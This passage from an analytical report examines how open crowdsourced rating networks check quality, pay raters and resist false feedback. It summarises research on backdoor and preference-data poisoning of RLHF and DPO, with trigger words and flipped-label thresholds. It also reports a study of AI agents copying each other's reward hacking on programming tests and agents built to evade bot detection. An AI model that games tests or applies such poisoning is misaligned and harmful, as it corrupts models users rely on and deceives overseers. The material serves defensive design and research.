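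*Decentralized Data Collection and Labeling at Scale* (Barragan, 2025) gives the blockchain company Sahara AI's account of a month-long trial in which more than 10,000 people did research and labelling tasks for points. Contributors first had to pass a quiz. Software then removed duplicate and incomplete submissions, other contributors voted on the rest, and Sahara AI's staff inspected a random sample of the submissions that voters accepted.

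Staff agreed with 92% of those acceptances. The rate was 94% for simple research and 88% for harder research, where voters had also rejected a third of submissions. This result is encouraging, but it comes from the company's staff checking its own system, and no independent audit supports it. It also excludes the submissions that voters rejected, so it doesn't show how many of those were good. Some of the questions were matters of taste, such as what to wear on a date, and 94% agreement on those may mean only that the answers were inoffensive.

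The better-paid technical tasks, such as getting an AI model to break its own rules, attracted a lot of poor work. Contributors sent in 239,126 submissions for the advanced tasks alone, and only about 10% of the technical submissions passed. Sahara AI could be this strict because a program can test whether a model has broken its rules, but it couldn't have checked opinions about tact this way.

For its next round, Sahara AI said it would ban people as soon as they could no longer reach the required accuracy. In its example, a task requires 80% accuracy, and two errors in the first five items lead to a ban. That rule would also ban about 8% of honest people who get 90% of items right on average. Operators usually count errors with hidden test questions, which look like ordinary work but have answers the operator already knows.

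Sapien operated on a larger scale than either of them, if its own numbers are right. Its chief executive claimed 1.9 million registered contributors in more than 110 countries (Pulse 2.0's *Sapien*). Its original design combined peer review, reputation, stake and slashing, which Sapien expected to create "powerful economic incentives for quality". After two years and 195 million tasks, Sapien wrote that it had learned how hard it is to measure quality reliably at scale. It no longer requires collateral on every project and concentrates on work that needs highly skilled reviewers.

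Sapien says in *Proof of Quality* that labellers consistently prefer long answers, even when shorter ones are more accurate. This admission is more persuasive than most company statements because Sapien had good reason to say the opposite. Neither stake nor identity checks would fix this bias, since the labellers may be honest. If most of them share it, a majority vote will approve it and slashing dissenters will reinforce it.

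Sapien's new approach is to have a few experts, ten in its example, judge a small set of items. It uses their answers to test AI judges, which then review the remaining millions. Sapien reports that in its first pilot on real product data, the system found all nine errors among 250 labels for a carmaker's training data and cut human review by 74%. Nine errors are too few to prove much, because a system that misses a quarter of all errors would still catch all nine about once in 13 tries. Sapien hasn't published an independent audit of the system. Even if it works, it largely replaces the crowd of anonymous raters with an AI model's interpretation of a few experts' preferences.

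### What timing, duplicates, classifiers and attention checks can show

A network that keeps using crowd raters has to decide whose ratings to discard. Timing is the easiest evidence to collect. Someone who compares two 200-word answers in three seconds hasn't read them. But a long response time doesn't prove that a rater read the answers. Someone who takes two minutes may have been doing something else, and Westwood's program adjusted its reading speed to match the education of the person it was pretending to be.

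Duplicate answers are good evidence of copying when people write text, because two strangers rarely produce the same paragraph, but they are much weaker evidence when there are only two possible answers. Suppose 1,000 honest raters all judge the same 20 comparisons, and any two raters agree on each comparison 75% of the time. Two given raters have about a 0.3% chance of agreeing on all 20. But 1,000 raters form 499,500 pairs, so around 1,600 honest pairs would match perfectly. With 50 shared comparisons, the expected number falls below one, so a perfect match is strong evidence of copying. However, the network must then pay every rater to judge the same 50 comparisons, and a copier can still escape detection by changing a few answers.

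Classifiers that detect AI-written text can't help if raters only click, because there is no text to check. A network can ask for a written reason, but then the classifier will also flag people who formed their own opinion and used a chatbot to write it in good English. Scale AI's supervisors were advised to use one such classifier, ZeroGPT. Rilla and colleagues warn that commercial detectors are opaque and come with no assurance that they work on text from newer models.

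Attention checks still catch careless people, but since Westwood's study, passing one suggests only that a person or a program read the question. Zhang and colleagues had more success with tests that exploit differences between how people and software work. Their best test looked for unnatural pasting or typing that was too fast or too even, and by itself flagged 37 of the 100 MTurk responses. Other tests hid an instruction in transparent text that only a program would read, or set tasks that are easy for a language model and nearly impossible for most people. A rating network could use the hidden instructions, but it could use the typing test only if raters had to type.

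These tests also depend on people not knowing them in advance. Zhang and colleagues asked outside experts to build agents that could pass as human. The six who didn't know what the survey contained all failed. The one who knew every test and could practise on them built an agent that passed every time. It took 22.5 minutes, against 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to earn $1, so running it for the pay would lose money. Someone who wanted to change a model might still accept that cost. A network that publishes its checking software, as a project committed to openness may want to do, gives everyone the same advantage that expert had.

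Even a very good test removes honest people, and how much this matters depends on how many cheats there are. Suppose a network applies the five tests to 1,000 accounts, catches every AI agent and wrongly flags 2.4% of humans. If 400 accounts are agents, it removes 414 accounts, and 14 of them belong to honest people. If only 40 are agents, it removes 63, and 23 of those are honest. The fewer cheats there are, the larger the share of removed accounts that belong to honest people. Discarding a few good ratings does little harm, but if the network also slashed the stake of every flagged account, more than a third of the accounts it took money from in the second case would belong to people who had done nothing wrong.

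### When the contributors are openly AI agents

Some networks may not need their contributors to be human, and Sapien already deliberately uses AI reviewers. These networks still need the agents to be honest. Vaid (2026) found in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* that agents pick up cheating from one another, so their mistakes can't be assumed to be independent.

Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to write a program and could check it against a set of tests, one of which passed only if the program gave an incorrect answer. The instructions were not to write code just to satisfy a test, and to stop and explain if the task couldn't be completed. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated.

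In teams, agents could read a record of what their teammates had submitted and whether an automatic check had accepted it. When the record contained only honest work, 4% of agents cheated, but 94% did when it contained an accepted cheat. Rejecting the cheat only partly prevented this. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Vaid also planted a single cheat in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

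Not all agents behave like this. About 80% of those in the study ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules. Every task was a programming problem, so nobody yet knows whether agents would copy dishonest ratings as readily as dishonest code.

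There is reason to worry that they would, because a public ledger of ratings and rewards looks a lot like Vaid's shared record. An agent could read the ledger and see that always choosing the longer answer gets paid. A network could hide ratings until a round ends, but agents would still see the earlier rounds, and the network would lose some of the openness that attracts contributors.

Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early enough. After a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record showed a cheat but not whether the system had accepted it, compared with 82% when the record showed that the system had accepted it. An audit that reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. A network that pays for ratings immediately and investigates them later therefore lets its agents see cheating rewarded before it is corrected.

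## Paying for judgments that have no answer key

A network that delays payment until it has checked a rating still needs a way to check opinions. It can mix in hidden test questions, pay raters when they agree with one another, or use peer prediction, which scores a rater's report by how well it predicts what another rater will say. Whichever method it uses has to distinguish careful raters from careless ones without penalising unusual taste.

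### Hidden test questions

A good test question has an answer that nearly everyone accepts, and it looks like the rest of the work. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) derives both requirements from a model of a company that can't see how much effort a rater makes. A wrong answer isn't evidence of carelessness if people split evenly over the question, and raters who can spot a test question can concentrate on it and rush everything else.

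To find suitable test questions, the researchers ran a reward model over existing preference data and kept the comparisons where its confidence was highest. In most of the six datasets they tried, the model's choice matched the human label for more than 90% of the comparisons in the top tenth by confidence. They then gave 90 people on Prolific rating tasks that contained either these realistic test questions or blatant ones such as "Please select the first option". Passing the realistic questions was a better sign that someone had rated the ordinary comparisons accurately.

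But a rater could get the easy questions right and click at random on the close ones, where the network most needs a human opinion. A rater who lies only about one company will pass unless a test question mentions it. Letting a reward model choose the questions is also risky. If the model is confidently wrong, for instance because it overrates long answers, raters who know better will fail the test. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest having human experts filter the list, which means the network needs trusted experts.

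Test questions also stop working once contributors recognize them. The researchers recommend using between a few tens and a hundred, and warn that a small set leaves the system open to attack. In a permissionless network, one person with many accounts can notice which questions recur, so the network needs a steady supply of new ones and someone to keep them secret.

Raters also adjust their effort to the test. When a network pays a bonus to everyone above a pass mark, adding test questions soon makes an unlucky failure almost impossible for a rater whose effort stays comfortably above the mark. That rater then has reason to relax until failure is a real possibility again. The researchers calculate that going from 100 test questions to 400 therefore cuts the uncertainty about who gets the bonus by only a little more than half.

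*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), by Liu, Wang and colleagues, an overlapping team, finds that pay that rises steadily with measured quality works better than pay that depends on reaching a pass mark. In the paper's model, when pay rises steadily, quadrupling the number of checks cuts the loss from not seeing a rater's effort to about a quarter of what it was.

### Paying for agreement

With agreement payments, the network gives two people the same comparison and pays them if their answers match, so it needs no test questions. This encourages care as long as reading carefully is the best way to guess the other person's answer, but it also gives people with unusual opinions a reason to hide them.

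*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) introduced the original peer prediction method to solve this problem. In its example, half of all products are good and half are bad. People like a good product 85% of the time and a bad one 45% of the time. A rater who dislikes a product should suspect it is bad, but the next rater still has a 54% chance of liking it. To match the next rater, the first should therefore claim to have liked it.

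The problem can compound when raters have to reduce a detailed impression to one of two answers. In a model from *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025), a rater with a borderline impression picks whichever answer others are likelier to give. That makes the popular answer more popular, so raters with slightly clearer impressions switch to it as well. Eventually everyone gives the same answer, and nobody gains by being the first to answer differently. This is a mathematical result about how self-interested raters would adapt, so it doesn't show how quickly real people would reach that point.

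### Scoring a report as a forecast

In Miller and colleagues' method, the network turns each rater's report into a forecast of the next one. From past data, it calculates a 54% chance that the second rater will like a product if the first disliked it, and a 71% chance if the first liked it. Once the second rater reports, the network scores the first by the probability that the forecast gave to that report, for example by using the natural logarithm of the probability.

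Someone who disliked the product can expect a score of −0.69 for saying so and about −0.75 for pretending to like it. The lie makes a match more likely, but it commits the rater to an overconfident forecast, which scores very poorly if the second rater disliked the product. The network can add a constant so that payments aren't negative, and multiply the scores until the advantage of honesty outweighs the effort of forming an opinion. Miller and colleagues also suggested collecting a bond in advance so that people couldn't leave after a bad score, much as networks now collect stake.

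The method has two large drawbacks for an open network. First, it requires knowing how opinions are distributed, and raters have to trust the network's calculation. That may be reasonable for products with years of ratings, but less so for new answers from a new chatbot.

Second, honest reporting is the best strategy only if the other rater is honest. If both raters always say they liked the product, each scores −0.34, which is better than the average of about −0.63 for two honest raters. Miller and colleagues suggest choosing the second rater at random after the reports are in, which makes collusion harder. Random selection helps much less if one person owns a large share of the accounts.

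### Subtracting the agreement that would happen anyway

A later kind of peer prediction needs less prior knowledge and removes the reward for always giving the same answer. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, built on a rule that Dasgupta and Ghosh had devised in 2013 for yes/no questions. Each person does several tasks, and some of them overlap. A rater earns a point for agreeing with another rater on a shared task, but loses a point if their answers on two unrelated tasks also agree:

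score = (1 if they agree on the shared task, otherwise 0) − (1 if they agree across unrelated tasks, otherwise 0)

Suppose Ana and Ben both judge whether reply 1 is kind. Ana also judges reply 2, and Ben judges reply 3. If both always answer "yes", they agree on reply 1 and earn a point. But Ana's "yes" on reply 2 also matches Ben's "yes" on reply 3, so they lose that point. Someone who always picks the left-hand answer in a preference comparison earns nothing for the same reason.

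Honest raters do better because they agree more often about the same reply than about different ones. To use one of Shnayder and colleagues' examples, suppose two honest raters both say "yes" to a reply 40% of the time, both say "no" 30% of the time, and otherwise disagree, so they agree on 70% of the replies they both rate. Each says "yes" 55% of the time, so their answers about different replies match 0.55² + 0.45² = 50.5% of the time. Their average score is the difference, 0.195.

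The last two rows of the table use invented figures. In them, half of the replies are long. A chatbot answers "yes" 55% of the time, and when two people ask it about the same reply, it gives them the same verdict 95% of the time.

| What both raters do | Agreement on the shared task | Agreement across unrelated tasks | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer honestly | 70% | 50.5% | 0.195 |
| Always answer "yes" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
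| Click at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Answer "yes" if the reply is long | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Ask the same chatbot | 95% | 50.5% | 0.445 |

A rater who always answers "yes" earns nothing, even if the other rater is honest. The honest rater says "yes" to 55% of replies whether or not the two are rating the same task, so the two percentages cancel out.

The score for any one task is still mostly luck. If the draws are independent, an honest rater's total over 50 tasks averages nearly 10 points but has a roughly 3% chance of being zero or less. Scores this noisy may be acceptable for deciding a bonus, but they are a poor basis for taking someone's savings.

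The rule also assumes that all the tasks look alike in advance and that raters don't know which ones will count as shared. If a network mixed harmless cooking questions with requests for dangerous advice, raters could mark every reply to a cooking question safe and every reply to a dangerous request unsafe, and get paid for agreeing without reading the replies.

Finer scales cause a different problem. If one person gives an essay a 1 out of 5, another is likely to give it a 1 or a 2. Raters can then earn more by merging neighbouring grades, for example by reporting 1 whenever they mean 1 or 2. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 grades that students on online courses had given one another. The condition that makes the simple rule safe held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with more. The researchers designed a broader version that also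 gives credit for related grades, so that no other strategy pays more than honesty. Both rules work only if raters have no other opinion to coordinate on.

### When raters share a cheap signal

Reply length and a chatbot's verdict are both signals that raters can observe with little effort and that lead different raters to the same answer. In the table, raters who use either signal without reading the replies earn more than twice as much as honest raters.

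Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, show that a cleverer formula can't reliably solve this. Their example is students grading one another's essays, where the low-effort signal might be length, formatting or the number of grammatical mistakes. Their proof covers any rule that pays people based only on their reports, without advance knowledge of how opinions are distributed. Such a rule can't distinguish the low-effort signal from careful opinions if both follow the same pattern of agreement. Both then earn the same reward, so everyone prefers the one that takes no effort.

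Raters won't necessarily find the low-effort signal. Gao and colleagues cite several experiments in which people reported honestly under peer prediction, and one in which they colluded on useless answers. But contributors to token networks seem likely to find that signal, because they can talk to one another, own several accounts and study past payments.

The researchers propose paying everyone a flat amount and having a trusted person check a random sample. This needs no more checks than adding the same checks to any of the peer prediction rules they examined, and it gives a stronger guarantee. Under peer prediction, someone who starts reading carefully while everyone else uses an easier signal loses money for disagreeing, so the checks have to make up for that loss as well. With flat pay, only the checks affect what a rater earns. The proof assumes that rewards cost nothing to give, which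 is true of grades in a course but not of tokens.

When the low-effort signal is a chatbot's answer, a network can make copying it less profitable. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the network ask a chatbot the same questions, then apply the multi-task rule only among questions on which the chatbot gave the same answer. Two raters who copied that chatbot perfectly would agree on the unrelated questions as well as the shared one, so they would score zero. Raters who share some insight that the chatbot lacks would still score above zero.

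The test used 10,461 preference comparisons, with some of the real raters replaced by simulated cheats who copied GPT-4, clicked at random or nearly always gave the most common answer. Given one real rater and one cheat, the ordinary multi-task rule scored the real rater higher 70% of the time, against 50% by chance. The adjusted rule did so 85% of the time. In the worst tenth of its trials, the ordinary rule's figure was 43% or lower, meaning it scored the cheat higher more often than not. The corresponding figure for the adjusted rule was 77%.

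That is a real improvement, but 85% is far too low to justify taking away stakes. The figure also comes from a test in which the network and the cheats used the same chatbot. When they used different ones, much of the cheats' agreement with real people often remained. The method also can't reliably catch a rater who forms an honest opinion and then blends it with the chatbot's.

The adjusted rule also creates a longer-term problem because it pays people for what they know beyond the chatbot. As chatbots get better at predicting human preferences, an honest rater can earn less. Before the adjustment, GPT-4's answers were already more closely related to human ratings than two experts' answers were to each other.

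### Raters who exaggerate to steer the model

Someone who wants to change a model may not care about the payment. Shnayder and colleagues explicitly exclude people with such outside interests, such as a reviewer who misreports a restaurant's quality to bring it more business. Miller and colleagues would raise the rewards until they outweigh the outside interest, but the network would have to know roughly how much that interest is worth.

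A rater can exaggerate a preference without giving any single answer that could be shown to be a lie. Suppose someone slightly prefers formal replies and honestly chooses the formal one in 60% of comparisons. The Bradley-Terry formula turns that into a gap of about 0.4 between the scores of formal and informal replies. If the same person exaggerates by choosing the formal reply 99% of the time, the gap becomes about 4.6, more than eleven times as large.

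Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that a single dishonest rater can cause an existing method for combining preferences to produce a model that is almost as bad as possible for the group. In their example, the rater strongly disagrees with everyone else and exaggerates a preference about a feature that nobody actually cares about. This is a worst case constructed for a proof, so it doesn't show how much damage a typical dishonest rater would do.

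They also show that making a method strategyproof, so that no rater can ever gain by misreporting, can greatly reduce average satisfaction with the model. A classic result in voting theory is that a strategyproof voting rule must either let one fixed voter decide or choose between two fixed options. Applied to RLHF, this means that with ten raters, any strategyproof method can deliver as little as a tenth of the average satisfaction that the best model would.

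The method therefore offers only approximate protection. It estimates each rater's preferences separately, then takes the median weight for each feature. Suppose five people's weights for formality are 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4. If the last person claims a weight of 50 instead, the average rises from 2.4 to 11.6, but the median remains 2. The method then chooses the model that does best under pessimistic assumptions about what remains uncertain.

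This works only if each rater supplies enough comparisons to estimate their preferences. Doubling the number of raters requires four times as many comparisons from each to keep one part of the error bound constant. An open network where thousands of people each rate a few answers is badly suited to this. The guarantee also assumes that preferences are weighted sums of known features and that a model can adjust those features independently. A median protects honest raters only while they hold most of the accounts.

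*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that raters become strategic once they understand how a system combines their answers. Keeping that method secret might discourage some manipulation, but it would make it harder for contributors to verify their rewards.

### What an audit has to threaten

A network can also pay raters a flat rate and use stake to penalize failed checks. Suppose a rater earns r for each judgment, and judging carefully takes time and effort worth c. The network audits a fraction p of judgments. Careless judgments fail an audit with probability d, and careful ones fail with probability f. A rater who fails loses both the payment and a stake S.

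The expected gain from a careful judgment is

r − c − p × f × (r + S)

and from a careless one

r − p × d × (r + S)

Being careful pays when the first amount is larger than the second. The payment r at the start of each line cancels out, leaving

p × (d − f) × (r + S) > c

The smallest stake that works is therefore just above

S = c / [p × (d − f)] − r

Gao and colleagues' condition for flat pay with spot checks has the same form. The audit rate, multiplied by how much better a careful rater does than a careless one when checked, must cover the cost of the effort.

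Suppose a judgment pays $0.10, careful work costs $0.08 and the network audits 2% of judgments. If the check is perfect, d is 1 and f is 0, so the stake must exceed $0.08 / 0.02 − $0.10 = $3.90. That is 39 times the payment, but contributors get the stake back if they do the work.

If the check catches 60% of careless judgments but also fails 30% of careful ones, the stake has to rise to 0.08 / (0.02 × 0.30) − 0.10, or about $13.23. Wrongful penalties then cost honest raters an average of 0.02 × 0.30 × $13.33 = $0.08 per judgment. They had only $0.02 left after the cost of their effort, so they now lose $0.06 on every judgment. Careless raters lose the same amount, so both groups do better to leave.

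To keep honest raters, the pay has to cover their effort and their wrongful penalties:

r ≥ c + p × f × (r + S)

At the smallest stake that works, p × (r + S) equals c / (d − f). Substituting this gives

r ≥ c + f × c / (d − f) = c × d / (d − f)

With these figures, the minimum is 0.08 × 0.60 / 0.30 = $0.16, and even then an honest rater only breaks even.

The audit rate p has dropped out of the result. More auditing lets the network use a smaller stake, but honest people then fail more audits and lose less each time. The total stays the same:

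| Share of judgments audited | Stake needed at $0.10 pay | Honest rater's expected wrongful penalty | Honest rater's expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $13.23 | $0.08 | a loss of $0.06 |
| 20% | $1.23 | $0.08 | a loss of $0.06 |
| 100% | $0.17 | $0.08 | a loss of $0.06 |

More auditing reduces the money contributors have to lock up, which matters to people with little capital, but it is expensive. If an expert charges $1 per check, auditing 20% of judgments adds an average of $0.20 to the cost of each one, twice what the rater earns.

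The stake also has to cover each judgment separately. If an account has 100 judgments awaiting a possible audit, all backed by a single $13.23 stake, being careless on every one saves $8 of effort and adds only about $3.30 to the owner's expected loss. Covering all 100 would take a stake of $1,323, while the work pays $10 in total.

### How good can the check be?

The required stake now depends on the difference between d and f, which can be small for matters of taste. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B by 70% to 30%, and the expert checking the work has the same 70% chance of preferring A. A careful rater will agree with the expert 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, and someone clicking at random will agree 50% of the time, so d is 0.50 and f is 0.42. With the same pay, effort and audit rate as before, the stake has to be $49.90, and honest raters need $0.50 per judgment to break even.

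A network can check raters more reliably by combining the results of many audits before it punishes anyone. In this example, keeping both kinds of mistake to 5% requires about 420 audits per rater. At an audit rate of 2%, a rater will have submitted about 21,000 judgments by then, and a cheat can abandon the account long before that.

Liu, Wang and colleagues reach similar numbers with real preference data. They estimate that in three of their four datasets, even an ideal examiner who knows how the whole population would vote needs 100 to 500 checks to judge one rater's commitment reasonably well. They point out that a company that can afford so many expert checks could hire the experts to do the rating instead. More audits don't help people with minority tastes either, because if someone honestly disagrees with the expert 60% of the time, each added audit only strengthens the apparent evidence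 that this person is cheating.

The researchers propose showing people some of the same comparisons twice. Someone clicking at random will contradict themselves half the time, but a careful person should usually repeat their first answer, even if it was unusual. If careful people contradict themselves 5% of the time, d is 0.50 and f is 0.05. The stake then falls to $8.79 and the minimum pay to just under $0.09.

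Discarding inconsistent raters can change the result. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The new verdicts may be better if, as the paper argues, many inconsistent answers don't express a real preference. But removing these raters may also exclude people who found the questions difficult for good reasons.

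Repeated questions also fail to catch anyone who follows a fixed rule. A rater who always picks the longer answer never contradicts themselves, and one who asks a chatbot may contradict themselves less often than a careful person does. If the chatbot changes its answer 3% of the time and honest people change theirs 5% of the time, d is smaller than f. No stake can then make honesty pay, and raising the stake increases the chatbot user's advantage.

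## How much false feedback it takes to change a model

No payment rule can stop a rater who is willing to lose money from submitting false comparisons, so some will probably end up in a network's training data. In standard RLHF, they affect the language model only through the reward model, and an attack can thoroughly corrupt the reward model while hardly changing the language model.

Most experiments try to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, such as a secret word.

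### From the reward model to the finished model

Rando and Tramèr used 42,537 comparisons in which people had picked the less harmful of two answers, and Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights. Altering 212 of the comparisons (0.5%) corrupted the reward models. With the secret word in the prompt, the smaller reward model preferred the safe answer in 42.5% of test pairs, down from 73.3%, and the larger one did so in 45.1%, down from 76.3%.

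The finished model was much harder to change. The table gives the results for the smaller model.

| Comparisons altered | Reward model prefers the safe answer, no trigger | Reward model prefers the safe answer, with trigger | Trigger makes the finished model harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | No |
| 1% (425) | 74.6% | 42.3% | No |
| 3% (1,276) | 74.1% | 38.2% | No |
| 4% (1,701) | 74.0% | 30.4% | No |
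| 5% (2,127) | 74.4% | 28.2% | Yes |
| 10% (4,253) | 74.1% | 27.2% | Yes, more strongly |

With 4% of the feedback altered, the reward model got about 70% of the triggered pairs wrong, yet the finished model stayed safe. One likely reason is that the language model writes its own answers during reinforcement learning, and the attacker can't choose them. A reward model that favours harmful answers has little effect if the language model hardly ever writes one. Rando and Tramèr also suspect that RLHF tolerates false labels because it already has to work with labels from honest raters, who often disagree.

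Altering fewer than 5% of the comparisons can still plant a backdoor. When reinforcement learning ran for two passes instead of one, 3% was enough, though the backdoor was weaker. It was also enough when all the altered comparisons were about murder, but then the effect mostly stayed within that topic. But the experiment favored the attacker by assuming that raters write their own prompts, that both stages use the same prompts, and that nobody checks the labels. A rater who only sees prompts chosen by the network can't add a secret word to them.

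In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) studied an attacker who can only reverse labels. They trained the 7-billion-weight LLaMA model with a public dataset of about 330,000 comparisons, and reversed 5% of the labels to favour longer answers. When they selected the comparisons carefully, the poisoned model wrote a longer answer than an unpoisoned one on 73% of prompts, and its average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens (words or parts of words). When they selected at random among comparisons where the shorter answer had won, the poisoned model wrote the longer answer on 57% of prompts. Random selection also did more damage to the model's safety, which would make the attack easier to notice.

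In another test, Wang and colleagues reversed labels only where the question began with "How". The model wrote longer answers on 70% of such questions and 54% of the rest. A trigger can therefore be an ordinary word already in the prompts. But they assumed the attacker could read the whole dataset and change any label. If an open network publishes its data, an attacker can read it, but their ability to change labels depends on how many accounts they have.

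The attacker in *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) could instead add whole comparisons, including answers written to praise or criticise one of six targets, such as Coca-Cola or Pfizer. The researchers added 3,500 comparisons to a dataset of 349,000 (1%) and 2,000 to one of 44,000 (4.6%). They also added the slanted answers to the examples that the language model, an 11-billion-weight FLAN-T5, was first trained to imitate. In each of three further rounds, the model wrote 32 answers to each prompt and was trained on the one the reward model scored highest.

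The attack worked in 18 of 24 cases. It counted as working if the target appeared with the intended slant in at least 10% of the final answers and that share was rising. Praise worked better than criticism. In 10 of the 12 cases with praise, the finished model praised the target in response to at least 95% of prompts. This would be easy to notice, because the model brought up the target even when it was irrelevant.

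Here reinforcement learning amplified the false feedback. The attack succeeded whenever the language model mentioned the target in more than 5.3% of its answers before reinforcement learning began. This fits the explanation that a corrupted reward model can reinforce mentions of the target only if the language model produces some.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in newer models, Llama 3 and Qwen3. Reversing 5% of the comparisons alone had almost no effect on the finished model. It did work on the larger models when the researchers had also altered 90 of the example answers used earlier in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns by imitation. Even the combination did not work on the smallest model, which has 1.7 billion weights.

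After training on honest comparisons, tests no longer detected the earlier backdoor, but false comparisons brought it back. Testing example answers and comparisons separately is therefore not enough to judge the safety of a network that buys both, especially if the same accounts supply them.

### Training directly on comparisons

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward model, so it lacks whatever protection that stage provides. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) used the same 42,537 comparisons as Rando and Tramèr to train Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models with about 7 billion weights each. An attacker who picked comparisons at random had to alter 4% to 5% of them to install a backdoor, about the same share as with RLHF.

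Falsifying a well-chosen 0.5% of the comparisons could do as much as falsifying a larger random share. GPT-4 rated answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5. Llama 2's score rose to 3.42 with 212 selected comparisons after five passes through the data, and to 3.43 with 1,701 random ones. Selecting the comparisons required a copy of the model already trained on clean data, and the most effective ones mostly differed between models. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of them, while Llama 2 had almost none in common with either. An outsider would struggle to make this selection for a company's private model, but it is much easier when a network publishes its model and its comparisons.

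In Sanderson and colleagues' tests, random changes to 1.5% of the comparisons made the finished model comply with 93% of harmful requests that contained the trigger, and changes to 2% made it comply with all of them. These thresholds are lower than Pathmanathan and colleagues', but the two teams used different models and scored success differently, so the difference doesn't show that newer models are easier to poison.

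Changing a model's behaviour everywhere is much harder than planting a backdoor. To make a model more harmful without a trigger, Pathmanathan and colleagues had to alter about 50% of the data when they selected it at random, and 25% even when they selected it carefully. In an experiment in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the comparisons favoured answers with a negative view of AI. The models, trained with DPO, learned to prefer those answers in nearly all the training pairs, but the preference only partly carried over to what they wrote for new prompts.

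The easiest way to plant a backdoor in a model is through the example answers it learns to imitate. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) compared training methods and found that about 50 false examples were enough in supervised fine-tuning, while RLHF was the hardest to backdoor. People who run these networks should worry at least as much about who writes the example answers as about who rates the model's output.

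### A share of the data or a fixed number?

Growth makes a network safer if an attack needs a fixed share of the data, but not if it needs a fixed number of false comparisons. If the share is 0.5%, for example, an attacker has to supply 50,000 of every ten million comparisons.

The best-known evidence for a fixed number comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text rather than from preferences. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. In every model, 250 false documents planted a backdoor that made it write gibberish, although the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. A hundred documents weren't enough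 for any model. When the researchers poisoned supervised fine-tuning, the number of false examples again mattered more than their share.

Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors survive later training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested this with a different backdoor, poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data. In one test on 4-billion-weight models, the trigger worked about 16% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and again after DPO, though individual runs ranged from 3% to 27%. When the poisoned text was written another way, the trigger almost never worked.

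*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studied preference feedback from an ordinary user who could only write prompts and rate the answers. The user got a 7-billion-weight model to produce false statements and gave them a thumbs up. With 100 such ratings among 10,000 honest ones, the model chose a false financial headline in 73% of multiple-choice questions, up from 34%. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of false ratings. A network paying $0.10 per rating would have paid the user $10 for the 100 false ones.

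The effect was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. It didn't repeat invented facts even after 2,000 false ratings among 5,000, and after 5,000 among 10,000 it repeated them only 16% of the time. The model learned to write insecure code more easily. After 200 false ratings among 2,000, 60% of its programs contained the security flaw. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to reinforce something a model already does than to make it contradict what it has learned. Most of these results come from a training method that learns from separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The effect was much smaller with DPO.

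Theory offers a reason to expect both patterns. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, analyse DPO for a simple class of models. In their analysis, reversing one comparison pushes the model by a fixed amount that can't exceed 2β, where β is a training setting. To move the model exactly to a chosen target, the reversed comparisons have to cancel the push g that the honest data would exert on a model at that target:

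number of reversals ≥ ‖g‖ / (2β)

If the amount of honest data doubles, an attacker who wants to change the model's behaviour everywhere needs about twice as much false data. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) studied attackers who add comparisons instead of reversing them. According to Yang and colleagues, the number of added comparisons needed also grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset.

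But honest comparisons do little to counter false ones on subjects they don't cover. No honest rater uses the secret word, and few may have rated answers about an obscure company. In those cases a fixed number of false comparisons could be enough, whatever their share of the total. The experiments don't settle this for RLHF, however. Rando and Tramèr found that poisoning 5% of the data and training for one pass worked better than poisoning 3% and training for two, although the model saw more poisoned prompts in the second case. They concluded that the share of poisoned data probably mattered more than the number of poisoned prompts the model saw.

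### Random noise, shared bias and targeted falsehood

Random noise from careless raters shrinks the gap between two answers without changing which one wins, as in the Yupp example, and a network can correct for it. If 70% of people prefer answer A and 10% of all labels are then reversed at random, A's share falls to 66%. A network that knows the error rate ε can recover the original share:

true share = (observed share − ε) / (1 − 2ε) = (0.66 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.70

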